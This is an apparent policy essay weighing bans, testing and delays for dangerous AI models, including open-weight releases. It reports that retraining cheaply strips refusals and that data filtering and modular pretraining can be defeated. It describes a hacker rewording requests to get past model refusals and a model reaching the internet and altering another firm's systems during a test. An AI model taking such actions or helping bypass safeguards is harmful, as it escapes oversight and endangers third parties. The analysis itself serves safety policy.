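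Such a rule would also reward developers for forbidding less. A jailbreak is a way around the developer's own restrictions, so a company could eliminate one by allowing the behaviour. Fable 5.1 lets all its users search source code for flaws, which, by Anthropic's description, is most of what the Amazon researchers needed a bypass to get from Fable 5. Anthropic had good reasons for the change, since defenders need to find flaws, but officials who only counted jailbreaks would have recorded it as an improvement in the safeguards.

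The opposing argument is that some capabilities are too dangerous to protect with safeguards that sometimes fail, because stopping 999 out of 1,000 attempts is not enough if the remaining one could start an epidemic. Anthropic has acted on a similar view. It kept Mythos Preview from the public in April because it did not yet have strong enough safeguards, and it blocked nearly all biology on Fable 5 instead of relying on a more precise classifier.

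These arguments conflict only if the same standard has to apply to every model. Let *H* be the expected harm that a model would add without safeguards, *B* the benefit of releasing it, and *s* the share of that harm that the safeguards fail to prevent. The release does more good than harm if

*s* × *H* < *B*, or *s* < *B* / *H*

If the unprotected model would do five times as much harm as good, safeguards that let through up to 20 per cent of the harm are enough. If it would do 1,000 times as much harm as good, the safeguards can let through no more than 0.1 per cent. Banning every model that can be jailbroken is therefore too strict in the first case, while even the best current safeguards may be too weak in the second.

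The tests of Fable 5 do not directly measure *s*. If the automated attacker's 5 per cent success rate were a fair estimate, release would be justified as long as the unprotected model did less than 20 times as much harm as good. But that attacker worked on simple tasks, and nobody was trying to close its account. More skilled attackers might succeed more often, though monitoring might stop some of them. To show that *s* was below 0.1 per cent, a developer would need to run much larger tests against expert attackers with all the safeguards running, and to keep the weights secure.

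## Open weights, removable safeguards and irreversible release

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, or someone steals them, only the model's trained refusals are left to prevent misuse. Users can remove these with further training, and the developer cannot take the copies back. A government might therefore allow a model as a closed product but block the publication of its weights.

Suppose that a model without safeguards would do five times as much harm as good. If it is closed and its safeguards let through 5 per cent of the harm, it does a quarter as much harm as good, and the release is worthwhile. If publishing the weights allows half of the harm, the model does two and a half times as much harm as good. Publication would then be justified only if openness made the model more than two and a half times as useful. Openness does let a hospital run the model without sending patient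 records to another company, for example, and lets researchers study the model's inner workings. But the developer would need evidence of a gain that large.

### What a developer can no longer do

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. After an update to the closed model GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

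A closed model's developer can also give different people different access. Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, which develops the open-weight GLM models, divide potential attackers into four groups in their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. These are ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and organisations with resources like those of an AI company. An open release gives all four groups the same access at once. Ordinary users don't need the skill to remove safeguards, because a professional team can do it and publish the altered model.

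If one person removes an open model's safeguards and shares the altered copy, others can use it without having to remove the safeguards themselves. In the earlier example of 20 groups trying to make a biological weapon, safeguards on a closed model kept the added risk to 0.004 attacks a year. If an altered copy were available to all 20 groups, the added risk would return to 0.04. The developer of a closed model can fix a jailbreak in days, but the altered copy would remain in circulation.

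The largest open models need expensive hardware, which limits their misuse to some extent. Concordia AI and Z.AI therefore expect misuse of frontier open-weight models to come mainly from well-resourced attackers. The cost is more likely to stop a lone beginner than a ransomware gang, which could rent the hardware.

### How little it costs to remove safeguards

Researchers often measure resistance to tampering by counting training steps, each of which makes a small change to the weights. Casper and colleagues report that within dozens of steps, attackers could consistently undo the best methods for suppressing harmful behaviour. Developers of new defences often claim resistance to thousands of training examples, but in tests by other researchers, the best have lasted only several hundred steps. Even an attack of thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

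Concordia AI and Z.AI cite research in which further training on as few as ten unrelated examples broke leading methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge. People also remove safeguards in practice. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, reports that hundreds of altered versions of gpt-oss appeared after its release, and that thousands of altered versions of advanced open models were available on Hugging Face.

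Researchers choose different attacks and define success differently, so no single success rate summarises this work. *TamperBench* (2026) addresses this by running nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models under common rules. A regulator could use such a test to compare models, but would still need to know how much an attacker might spend.

A researcher at the non-profit CivAI asked a Chinese open-weight model without its safeguards how to make poliovirus, and it answered. This shows that the refusals were gone, but the danger depends on whether the instructions would work. Removing refusals gives an attacker whatever information the model already contains, so some researchers have tried to build models that lack the dangerous information.

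### Filtering the training data

In the best-known test of this idea, *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, removing documents related to biological threats from the training data of some of them. A program first searched every document for suspicious terms. In one version of the filter, a classifier then checked some of the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back. The stricter version, without this check, removed about 8 per cent of the documents in the main phase of training. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computation needed to train the model.

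The researchers tested the models with questions about weapons-related biology that is harmless in itself. The filtered models did much worse than an unfiltered one on these questions, and about as well on unrelated subjects. They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, using up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this over ten times better than models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training.

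Filtering failed when the researchers gave the model a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's internal processing of dangerous material, still worked in that case but did not withstand retraining. Even retraining on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly undid it, so a company that adapted such a model for its own business could remove the protection by accident.

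| Defence | Hostile retraining | Passage containing the answer | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Resisted | Failed | Failed |
| Circuit breaking | Failed | Resisted | Failed |
| Filtering and circuit breaking | Resisted | Resisted | Failed |

O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right passage may not need the model, because they could read the passage themselves. That is a good answer if the passage is easy to understand, but a weaker one if the attacker is a beginner who needs the model to explain a research paper, or if the model can find papers that the attacker would not.

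The retraining attack took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, which would cost about $100 at an assumed $3 an hour each. The experiment shows that filtering can defeat a $100 attack, but a group with $10,000 could do a hundred times as much training. Casper and colleagues accept that enough retraining on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can only make the attack harder.

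It is also uncertain whether the result applies to frontier models, which are much larger and may infer dangerous facts from harmless material. OpenAI wrote that it had filtered hazardous biosecurity material from the training data for its 2025 open-weight model (Fortune, 2025). Casper and colleagues cite a study that found this filtering ineffective. They suggest that the details of the filtering method may matter a great deal, but developers rarely publish them.

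Filtering seems to work best when a developer removes a whole field of technical knowledge. It has worked less well for narrow scientific topics and for general behaviour such as refusing harmful requests. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether filtering can limit hacking skills, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Even if filtering made open models safe enough in biology, it might do little to reduce the cyber risks that concerned American officials in June.

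### Tamper-resistant training and removable modules

A developer can also train the finished model to resist tampering, for instance by simulating attacks during this training. Casper and colleagues found that these defences tend to fail against kinds of attack their designers had not used. The defences that survived repeated retraining usually made the model less knowledgeable and less fluent.

One likely reason is that the dangerous knowledge is still in the model. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined models trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity material. Most of the methods it tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A regulator who only asked such a model questions might conclude that the knowledge was gone, so the test should include an attempt to recover it.

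Filtering the training data removes knowledge from every copy of the model. Anthropic calls it "a blunt instrument", because a developer who wants one version for a vetted virology laboratory and another for the public has to train two models. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research company AE Studio and Anthropic, describes a cheaper method. The developer adds a small module to the model for each sensitive subject and directs most of what the model learns about that subject into the module. Deleting the module then removes most of that knowledge.

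Roland and colleagues tried this on a model with 800 million parameters, using modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialist computer code. Deleting modules worked nearly as well as never training on the material, and the knowledge was hard to restore through malicious retraining. By contrast, a model trained to forget the material after learning it recovered almost all of its ability when retrained. In another experiment, where half of the training data had no subject labels, the modules isolated the sensitive knowledge better than filtering did.

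A developer could use this method to publish a model's weights without the virology module and offer the complete model only to vetted laboratories. The published model would resemble a filtered one, so it could probably also use dangerous information that a user supplied.

The work is preliminary, and Anthropic has not used the method in its products. The largest model in the experiments had 5 billion parameters. As models grew, deleting a module left them further behind a complete model of the same size, but the larger models still retained more knowledge of the deleted subject than the smaller ones did. A frontier model without its virology module might therefore still retain enough knowledge to be dangerous. The researchers measured how well the models predicted text on each subject, which is only indirect evidence of whether the models could help with an attack. The researchers have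 not yet worked out how to train a modular model to follow instructions.

### The value of waiting

A developer can publish a closed model's weights later, but cannot make an open-weight model closed again. If better evidence is coming, waiting keeps both choices available until it arrives, a benefit economists call option value.

Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous. Publishing its weights would bring $1 billion in benefits if the model is safe and a net loss of $5 billion if it is dangerous. Another six months of testing would reduce the benefits by $200 million. For simplicity, assume that the tests never mistake a safe model for a dangerous one, and that a closed version would be just as useful as an open one.

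| Decision | Calculation, in billions of dollars | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights now | 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 | $0.40 billion |
| Wait for a test that catches every dangerous model | 0.9 × 0.8 | $0.72 billion |
| Wait for a test that catches 60% of them | 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.04 × 5 | $0.52 billion |
| Release as a closed model now, and withdraw it if misuse appears, limiting the loss to $0.5 billion | 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 0.5 | $0.85 billion |

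Publishing the weights now would do more good than harm on average, but waiting for even an imperfect test would be better. For the closed version, immediate release is the best choice because the developer can withdraw it. The model and its chance of being dangerous are the same in both cases, so the best choice differs only because the developer can't reverse the release of the weights.

More generally, let *p* be the probability that the model is dangerous, *L* the loss if it is, *d* the share of dangerous models that the test would catch, and *c* the benefit lost by waiting if the model is safe. If publication would otherwise be worthwhile, waiting is better when

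*p* × *d* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *c*

With the figures above, the test must catch more than 36 per cent of dangerous models to justify the delay. If officials would learn nothing from the test, *d* is zero and the delay only does harm.

#### Whether the argument justifies waiting for ever

Critics reply that some better test is always six months away, so officials could keep using the same argument to delay a release. Waiting also keeps the model from people who would use it well. Fortune (2026) reported that David Sacks, the White House adviser, objected to a proposed AI regulator partly because models would wait in "long queues" for testing and approval.

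The calculation does not support endless delay if officials update their estimate of the risk after each test. If the model passes the test that catches 60 per cent of dangerous models, the chance that it is dangerous falls from 10 per cent to about 4.3 per cent. A second delay for an equally good and independent test would then prevent an expected loss of $128 million but cost $191 million in expected benefits, so the developer should publish.

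But to an official who ignored the first result and still put the chance of danger at 10 per cent, the second delay would seem to prevent a loss of $300 million at a cost of only $180 million. The official would keep choosing to wait, and after five delays the whole $1 billion benefit would be gone. The critics are therefore right to fear this argument when it is used by an official who never has to say what evidence would be enough. Officials can reduce this risk by deciding before each test which result would end the wait.

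Sometimes a government delays a release to wait for better defences as well as better evidence. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) suggest in *The Next Mythos Moments* that a few weeks may have been enough for defenders to use Mythos to find and repair flaws in important software. Vaccines, protective equipment and systems for detecting new diseases take much longer to prepare. A short delay is therefore easier to justify for a model that is dangerous mainly because it can hack. If a model could help make a biological weapon, adequate defences might not be ready until the model was obsolete, and the government would have to decide whether to accept the risk without them.

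### Positions on the test for open models

In a July 2026 statement for Anthropic, Amodei proposed mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He opposed banning open weights as a category and wrote that testing should show whether open models are more dangerous. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models likewise advises developers of open and closed models to take the same core safety measures before release. Özcan and colleagues note that the code encourages developers of open models to concentrate on safeguards and documentation before release, because they can hardly monitor the models afterwards.

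Officials could apply a single test to open and closed models in two ways. If they test each model with its safeguards in place, an open model may pass because of refusals that somebody will remove soon after release. If they assess how much harm will follow the release, they have to test the open model without its refusals and after hostile retraining. The second approach is fair to both kinds of model, but it is harder for an open model to pass, and few developers are prepared for it. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such retraining tests before release.

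The main argument for holding open-weight models to a stricter standard is that a mistake about one is harder to correct than a mistake about a closed model with the same test score and the same remaining uncertainty. Concordia AI and Z.AI recommend treating an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one. They would also adjust the standard to the state of society's defences, so a model that is too dangerous to publish this year might be acceptable once those defences improve. Z.AI supports the stricter standard even though it publishes open-weight models itself.

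Leicht and Phillips-Robins warn that the standard for open models could become prohibitively high if officials assume that attackers will remove every safeguard. They also fear that officials with no proper way to test open models would ban one that frightened them. They want CAISI to develop tests for open models before that happens. Their argument could also appeal to supporters of open models, since a developer cannot prove that a model is safe enough without an accepted test.

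Other proposals would make openness a matter of degree. Özcan and colleagues suggest stricter conditions for more advanced models, and perhaps giving the weights of some only to verified users for approved purposes. Concordia AI and Z.AI sort models into three zones:

- **Green:** the developer may publish the weights, because the risk is acceptable even if people remove the safeguards.
- **Yellow:** the developer limits access or releases the model in stages.
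- **Red:** the developer suspends the release.

Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages. Vetted security partners tested the model first, then other users got access over the internet, and Z.AI published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations. Delaying only the weights is less disruptive than withholding the model entirely, because people can use it while the developer gathers evidence. But watching people use a closed version does not show what attackers could do by retraining it, so the developer has to test that separately. Giving verified users the weights is riskier than letting them use the model over the internet, since a single leak would make the weights available to everyone.

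Nvidia, Meta and Microsoft belong to a coalition that opposes early restrictions on models themselves. The coalition argues that open models increase competition and strengthen cyber defence, and that restrictions could leave the market to a few closed developers (Gao, 2026, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*). Amodei agrees that open models help competition, but doubts that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He is most worried about biology, where an attacker might need only widely available materials, while a defence could take years to produce and distribute.

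Both sides have commercial interests. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that closed developers would benefit from greater scrutiny of open models, and that Sacks has warned of regulatory capture, in which large companies use safety rules to keep out competitors. Masnick (2026) points out that Anthropic has never released an open-weight model, and argues that its proposals would ban whatever makes such models good. On the other side, Nvidia sells chips to companies that run open models. These interests are a reason to check each side's evidence carefully, but they do not show which side is right about the risk.

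### The exclusion from the American review

The Trump administration's voluntary review apparently excludes open-weight models. Officials described the framework to companies at a White House meeting on 4 August. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed model that has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. It also says that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after their release.

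Reports differ on which open models the framework excludes. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) described an exemption for open-weight models made by American companies, while Axios reported that the framework excluded open models in general. Limits on the use of Chinese models were being negotiated separately, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

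The exclusion may not last. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials at the same meeting said they were considering extending the review to open-weight models. The framework was still unpublished in October, so outsiders cannot confirm whether the exclusion reported in August still applies. Open-source developers have had little chance to influence the framework, because the administration largely left them out when it previewed it, as Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*.

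MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that any good reason to review closed models is also a reason to review open ones. His main example is Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1. During a cybersecurity test, the model reached the internet because a testing company had misconfigured the system, and it altered another company's internal systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. Under the exclusion for open models, publishing the weights would remove that version from the review, even though Meta could not recall it if something went wrong.

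MacCarthy considers the objection that reviewing an open model's safeguards is pointless because attackers can remove them. He replies that people can remove a closed model's safeguards too, by retraining it through the developer's service or by training a copy on its answers. This is true, but the developer can monitor or shut down its retraining service, and a copy trained on a model's answers may be less capable than the original. A better reply is that a review can measure what the model can do without its safeguards, which is useful to know whether or not the safeguards last.

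He also argues that a ban on a dangerous open model could be enforced, because most people get the weights from sites such as Hugging Face or run them on the servers of large cloud companies, and American law can reach both. He admits that the law cannot easily reach foreign companies and data centres, and proposes cooperation with China to deal with them.

Officials with few testers might reasonably exclude open models at first, since Dahlkamp and colleagues reported in August that these did not yet match the best American closed models. A capability threshold would achieve the same thing without a special exemption. Weaker open models would fall below it, and officials would review the first one to reach it before its developer published the weights.

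## Whether a ban reduces the danger or moves it elsewhere

If a government blocks a closed model but leaves open-weight models available, some attackers will use the open-weight models instead. This shift of harmful use to a substitute is called displacement. It can cancel much of a ban's benefit, and because defenders also lose access to the blocked model, the ban may do more harm than no ban.

### A formula for the net effect

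Let *h* be the harm that attackers would do with the model, and *d* the harm that defenders would prevent with it. After a ban, a share *s* of the attackers switch to a substitute that is *r* times as effective for them. They still do *h* × *s* × *r* of harm, so the net effect of the ban is

harm prevented = *h*(1 − *s* × *r*) − *d*

Suppose that *h* is 100, *d* is 50, and four attackers in five switch:

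| Substitute's effectiveness (*r*) | Harm attackers still do | Harm the ban stops | Harm defenders no longer prevent | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 60 | 40 | 50 | −10 |
| 0.2 | 16 | 84 | 50 | +34 |

The ban increases harm in the first row and reduces it in the second. With these figures, it reduces harm only if *s* × *r* is below 0.5. In general, *s* × *r* must be below 1 − *d*/*h*.

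The formula assumes that defenders cannot switch, but some can. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. If defenders in the first row switched as readily as attackers, and the substitute worked as well for them, they would recover 60 per cent of their loss. The ban would then prevent 20 units of harm instead of adding 10. If both sides switch equally, a substitute makes a ban less useful but cannot make it harmful, as long as *h* is greater than *d*.

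The claim that a ban backfires therefore often depends on attackers adapting faster than defenders. Henry Papadatos, of the non-profit SaferAI, told The Next Web that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. He meant this as an argument against publishing dangerous models, but it also suggests that hospitals would recover from a ban more slowly than gangs.

Safeguards also affect *r*. A less capable substitute could be more useful to an attacker if it never refused a request or closed an account. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes a hacker in Addis Ababa who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. In more than 1,000 sessions, the two models flagged ten violations, and he got past those by rewording his requests. Uren thinks the hacker could now do the same work with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight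 model that runs on a user's own computer, which would put *r* close to 1 in his case.

Police operations against criminal software give some idea of how quickly attackers switch. Uren recounts that an international operation disrupted Bumblebee, a program for delivering malware, in May 2024, but it was back by October. Another service returned within three months. Criminals whose tools disappeared often moved to a rival's, but the security company Proofpoint found that rebuilding their attacks took time and effort. This suggests that *s* is low at first and rises over several months. Changing AI models may be quicker, since a hacker might only have to connect existing software to a different model.

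### How far open-weight models trail

The value of *r* depends largely on how far the best available substitute is behind the banned model. Researchers usually express this lag in months, by finding the earlier closed model that an open one matches. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several such estimates. CAISI has made others, including one for the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. In July the UK institute published its first analysis of the question, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

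| Estimate | Abilities compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| CAISI on DeepSeek V4 Pro, tested April 2026 | General | About 8 months |
| CAISI on GLM-5.2, July 2026 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI on GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| AISI on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
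| Epoch AI on GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

These figures show no clear trend. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in cyber capabilities for models released between January and September 2025, so by its tests the gap had narrowed. But Epoch AI's estimate of the lag in general capabilities grew slightly over a similar period. The two organisations use different tests, and a single strong release can change the result.

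Measuring a gap in months can also make it look small. Epoch AI found that the four-month lag amounted to 8 points on its capability index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, argues in his newsletter Interconnects that closed models tend to be more robust than open ones with similar benchmark scores (*My bets on open models, mid-2026*, 2026). If he is right, attackers would lose more by switching to open models than the scores suggest.

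The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July, and how it compares with other models depends heavily on the test. It beat Fable 5 in a ranking of front-end coding, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 was far behind the best American models at hacking. On average, K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step simulated attack The Last Ones, while those models reached step 28.5. In tests on 41 software flaws, the best models gained the ability to run arbitrary code on the target for 20 flaws on average, while K3 never did.

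However, K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. Mythos Preview was the first model to do so, in April, and K3's weights were public by the end of July. An attacker who can keep trying therefore had to wait less than four months for an open model that could succeed at all, but longer for one that could succeed reliably.

### How quickly the cost falls

An ability that only a few rich organisations can afford is less dangerous than one that anybody can buy. AISI compared open models with earlier closed models that had roughly the same cyber abilities, using tasks that both solved every time. At advertised prices, the open GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 a task, compared with $15.17 for the closed Opus 4.6. The open DeepSeek V4 Pro cost 28 cents a task, about 45 times less than the $12.50 for Opus 4.5, a closed model released only five months earlier.

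Training gets cheaper too. Ho and colleagues estimated that training becomes six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a company could repeat a $1 billion training run for about $170 million after one year and $28 million after two, if the price of computing stayed the same. More companies could then build a substitute for a blocked model. Users' equipment also matters less over time. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

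Lambert made the opposite point in April in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*. He guessed that a model the size of Mythos would need about 100 high-end chips, at roughly $10,000 a day, which is more than most people who could download it can afford. But an attacker can pay a hosting company for a small share of those chips. AISI estimated that a full attempt at its simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2. Running costs are a better barrier against attackers who must avoid hosting companies because they might be noticed.

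### What a delay of some months is worth

Now treat the figures in the formula as monthly, with *h* at 100, *d* at 50 and *s* at 0.8. Suppose that the best substitute is 0.2 times as effective as the banned model in the first month, and improves by 0.1 each month until it is equally effective:

| Month of the ban | *r* | Net effect that month | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | +34 | 34 |
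| 3 | 0.4 | +18 | 78 |
| 5 | 0.6 | +2 | 90 |
| 6 | 0.7 | −6 | 84 |
| 9 | 1.0 | −30 | 18 |
| 10 | 1.0 | −30 | −12 |

The government should lift this ban after five months. If the ban is still in place by the tenth month, it will have done more harm than good. Officials will not know these numbers in practice, but they can test the leading open models every month or two and end a ban when one of them matches the blocked model.

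The table is based on the assumption that harm prevented in one month never happens later. Some of it might only be postponed, because a gang that cannot exploit a flaw in June may be able to in November with an open model. A delay prevents that harm only if somebody repairs the flaw in the meantime. If defenders fix 15 per cent of the remaining flaws each month, about 38 per cent are left after six months, compared with 83 per cent if they fix 3 per cent a month.

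The value of a delay depends partly on whether defenders can use the banned model. AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders who have access to the best closed systems. The June order gave the US government time to strengthen its security, but it also took Mythos 5 away from the Glasswing partners who were meant to be using it to find flaws.

A security fix protects users only once they install it. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had used public Firefox fixes that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each. Delaying a model's release could therefore help attackers who have an open model if defenders publish many fixes during the delay but distribute them slowly.

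Six months is also a long time at the current rate of progress. AISI estimated in February that the length of cyber tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a lag of four to seven months would mean that the best closed models can do tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as open ones can.

#### Making the lag longer

Governments can try to delay substitutes for a blocked model. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but did not. A person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against copying by distillation. An American rule that took effect on 19 November also restricts Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. Moonshot expects the interval between its major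 releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely.

A ban could lengthen the lag, because competitors cannot distil a model they cannot use. The White House says that Moonshot built K3 by distilling Fable on an industrial scale. If that is true, allowing the release of Fable 5 helped create a substitute for it, and the formula understates the benefit of a ban because it treats *r* as independent of the decision. The public had access to Fable 5 for less than three weeks in total before K3 came out, which left little time for copying, but that may have been enough if Moonshot used Fable's answers only in the last stage of training.

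Restrictions on supply can backfire over time. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) cites a study of a 2007 American rule on exports to China. The rule reduced imports of the controlled goods at first, but the affected Chinese firms and their suppliers then spent more on research and filed more patents in the same technologies. Stout concludes that export controls can at best cause a delay.

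### The foreign availability test

American export law has long had a test for displacement. Under the Export Administration Act of 1979, the Commerce Department could find "foreign availability" if all of these were true:

- A product from outside the United States was of comparable quality.
- The country that the control was aimed at could actually get it.
- The supply was large enough to make the American control ineffective.

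The department then generally had to stop requiring licences for the product, unless the President decided that national security required the control. If he did, the government was supposed to negotiate with the other supplying countries to get them to restrict the product too. In July 1989 Commerce Secretary Robert Mosbacher lifted controls on a common type of desktop computer after finding that Soviet-bloc countries could buy similar ones elsewhere. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney objected to the decision.

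The 2018 law that replaced most of the 1979 Act includes a milder policy statement that controls imposed by one country alone are generally less effective when the item is widely available abroad.

Anthropic's defence of Fable 5 in June resembled a foreign-availability argument. Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, had reproduced the attack code in the Amazon report. That showed comparable quality on one task, but the order covered the whole model, and no foreign model matched Fable 5's full abilities.

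The test fits AI models imperfectly. The condition about quantity means little for an open model because anyone can copy its weights without limit, whereas a factory abroad may take years to supply enough computers. Quality also changes faster than it did for desktop computers. If officials took six months to decide whether a foreign substitute was good enough, their answer could be out of date before they gave it. The test was also designed for controls that keep goods from particular countries, while a ban on a dangerous model may be aimed at criminals anywhere, including in the United States.

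### American controls on encryption

In the early 1990s the United States treated strong encryption software as a munition. Companies could generally export only products with keys of up to 40 bits, short enough for a well-equipped attacker to try every possible key. Netscape therefore made one browser with 128-bit keys for Americans and a weaker one for everyone else. In August 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, tried keys for about eight days until he could read a message protected by the weaker version.

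Strong encryption was spreading anyway. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon appeared abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years and dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. Supporters also printed the program's source code as a book, which they could legally export, so that people overseas could scan it and rebuild the software.

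President Clinton put the Commerce Department in charge of commercial encryption exports in 1996, but his order exempted them from the foreign availability rules because he had determined that they could harm national security even where comparable foreign products existed. By 1999 researchers led by Lance Hoffman at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. In January 2000 the government lifted most of the restrictions.

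This history is good evidence that determined users will find a substitute, but the controls still affected everyone else. For most of the decade, ordinary customers abroad used whatever encryption their browser came with, and intelligence agencies benefited. In the terms of the formula, *s* was high for skilled users and low for the rest. The history therefore doesn't prove that a state cannot control software, as opponents of AI bans often claim. The harm to defenders also outlasted the policy. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could force many websites and browsers to fall back on the weak export-grade encryption, which their makers had never removed.

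A frontier model differs from PGP in several ways. One programmer could write PGP, while only a few organisations can train a frontier model, and they depend on chips that governments can restrict. A government can also cut off the users of a closed model, because they never received a copy. Encryption mainly protects its users, whereas officials fear that AI models could help someone attack other people. Open-weight models are much more like PGP after release, because their weights can be copied as easily as PGP was.

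### The dispute over Chinese open models

The release of Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 revived proposals to keep American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), officials had considered four measures the year before:

- adding Chinese AI companies to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to them
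- an official warning about Chinese models from the National Security Agency and the White House cyber office
- an executive order letting American companies host Chinese models only if they could guarantee security and accepted liability for breaches
- supply-chain rules aimed at Chinese open models

Officials who worried about stifling innovation stopped all four. Some of those officials had since left the government, and K3 strengthened the position of those who wanted restrictions. David Sacks, by then an outside adviser, responded that the leading closed developers wanted the government to eliminate their open competitors.

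Other senior officials distinguished open models from stolen technology. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios defended ordinary distillation and open models but accused Moonshot of covertly copying American technology. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and Entity List designations were possible when such copying amounted to theft.

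On 24 July a large group of companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, replied with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They accepted that modified versions of open models are "difficult to trace or reverse", but argued against a ban because defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. OpenAI's signature makes Sacks's description of the closed developers harder to defend, although the company could still be lobbying in private.

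Anthropic did not sign. In its statement a few days later, Amodei argued that barring American businesses from Chinese models would do nothing to stop cyber or biological attacks, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". The formula supports his argument, because if the ban does not apply to the attackers, they keep using the same model. The ban then prevents none of *h*, and its only effect on security is the loss of *d*.

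Amodei's argument is weaker against a ban that also covered hosting companies. Many attackers cannot afford to run a large model themselves, so losing American hosts would hinder them somewhat, even if they could move to a foreign one. Aside from attackers, supporters of restrictions also worry that Chinese models contain hidden backdoors or that American companies will come to depend on them. Either would be a reason to limit what businesses use, but officials would need evidence of a backdoor or of dependence, not just evidence that the model can hack.

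Besides mandatory testing, Amodei proposed tighter controls on chips and action against industrial-scale distillation. Both would slow the development of substitutes and so lower *r*. Like a ban, they would also protect Anthropic from cheaper competitors.

Blocking a free download would be legally difficult. Stout points out that an Entity List designation restricts exports to the listed company and does not stop an American from downloading a public model, though Axios described it as effectively cutting off American access. Emergency economic powers exempt informational materials, and courts used that exemption in 2020 to block some restrictions on TikTok. Stout expects rules on services and transactions to have a better chance in court.

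By November the administration was considering a much milder measure. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reports a plan to make companies such as Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen, disclose on their websites that they use Chinese AI. Officials had not restricted or punished any Chinese AI company over the models.

### Whether restricting one model controls the ability

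*Model Panic*, a paper from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, argues that governments can restrict a particular model but not its capabilities. After Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected partners in April, the security firms Vidoc and Aisle used older open-weight models on the same software and reported comparable results within weeks. Aisle ran many weaker models in parallel instead of relying on one very good one.

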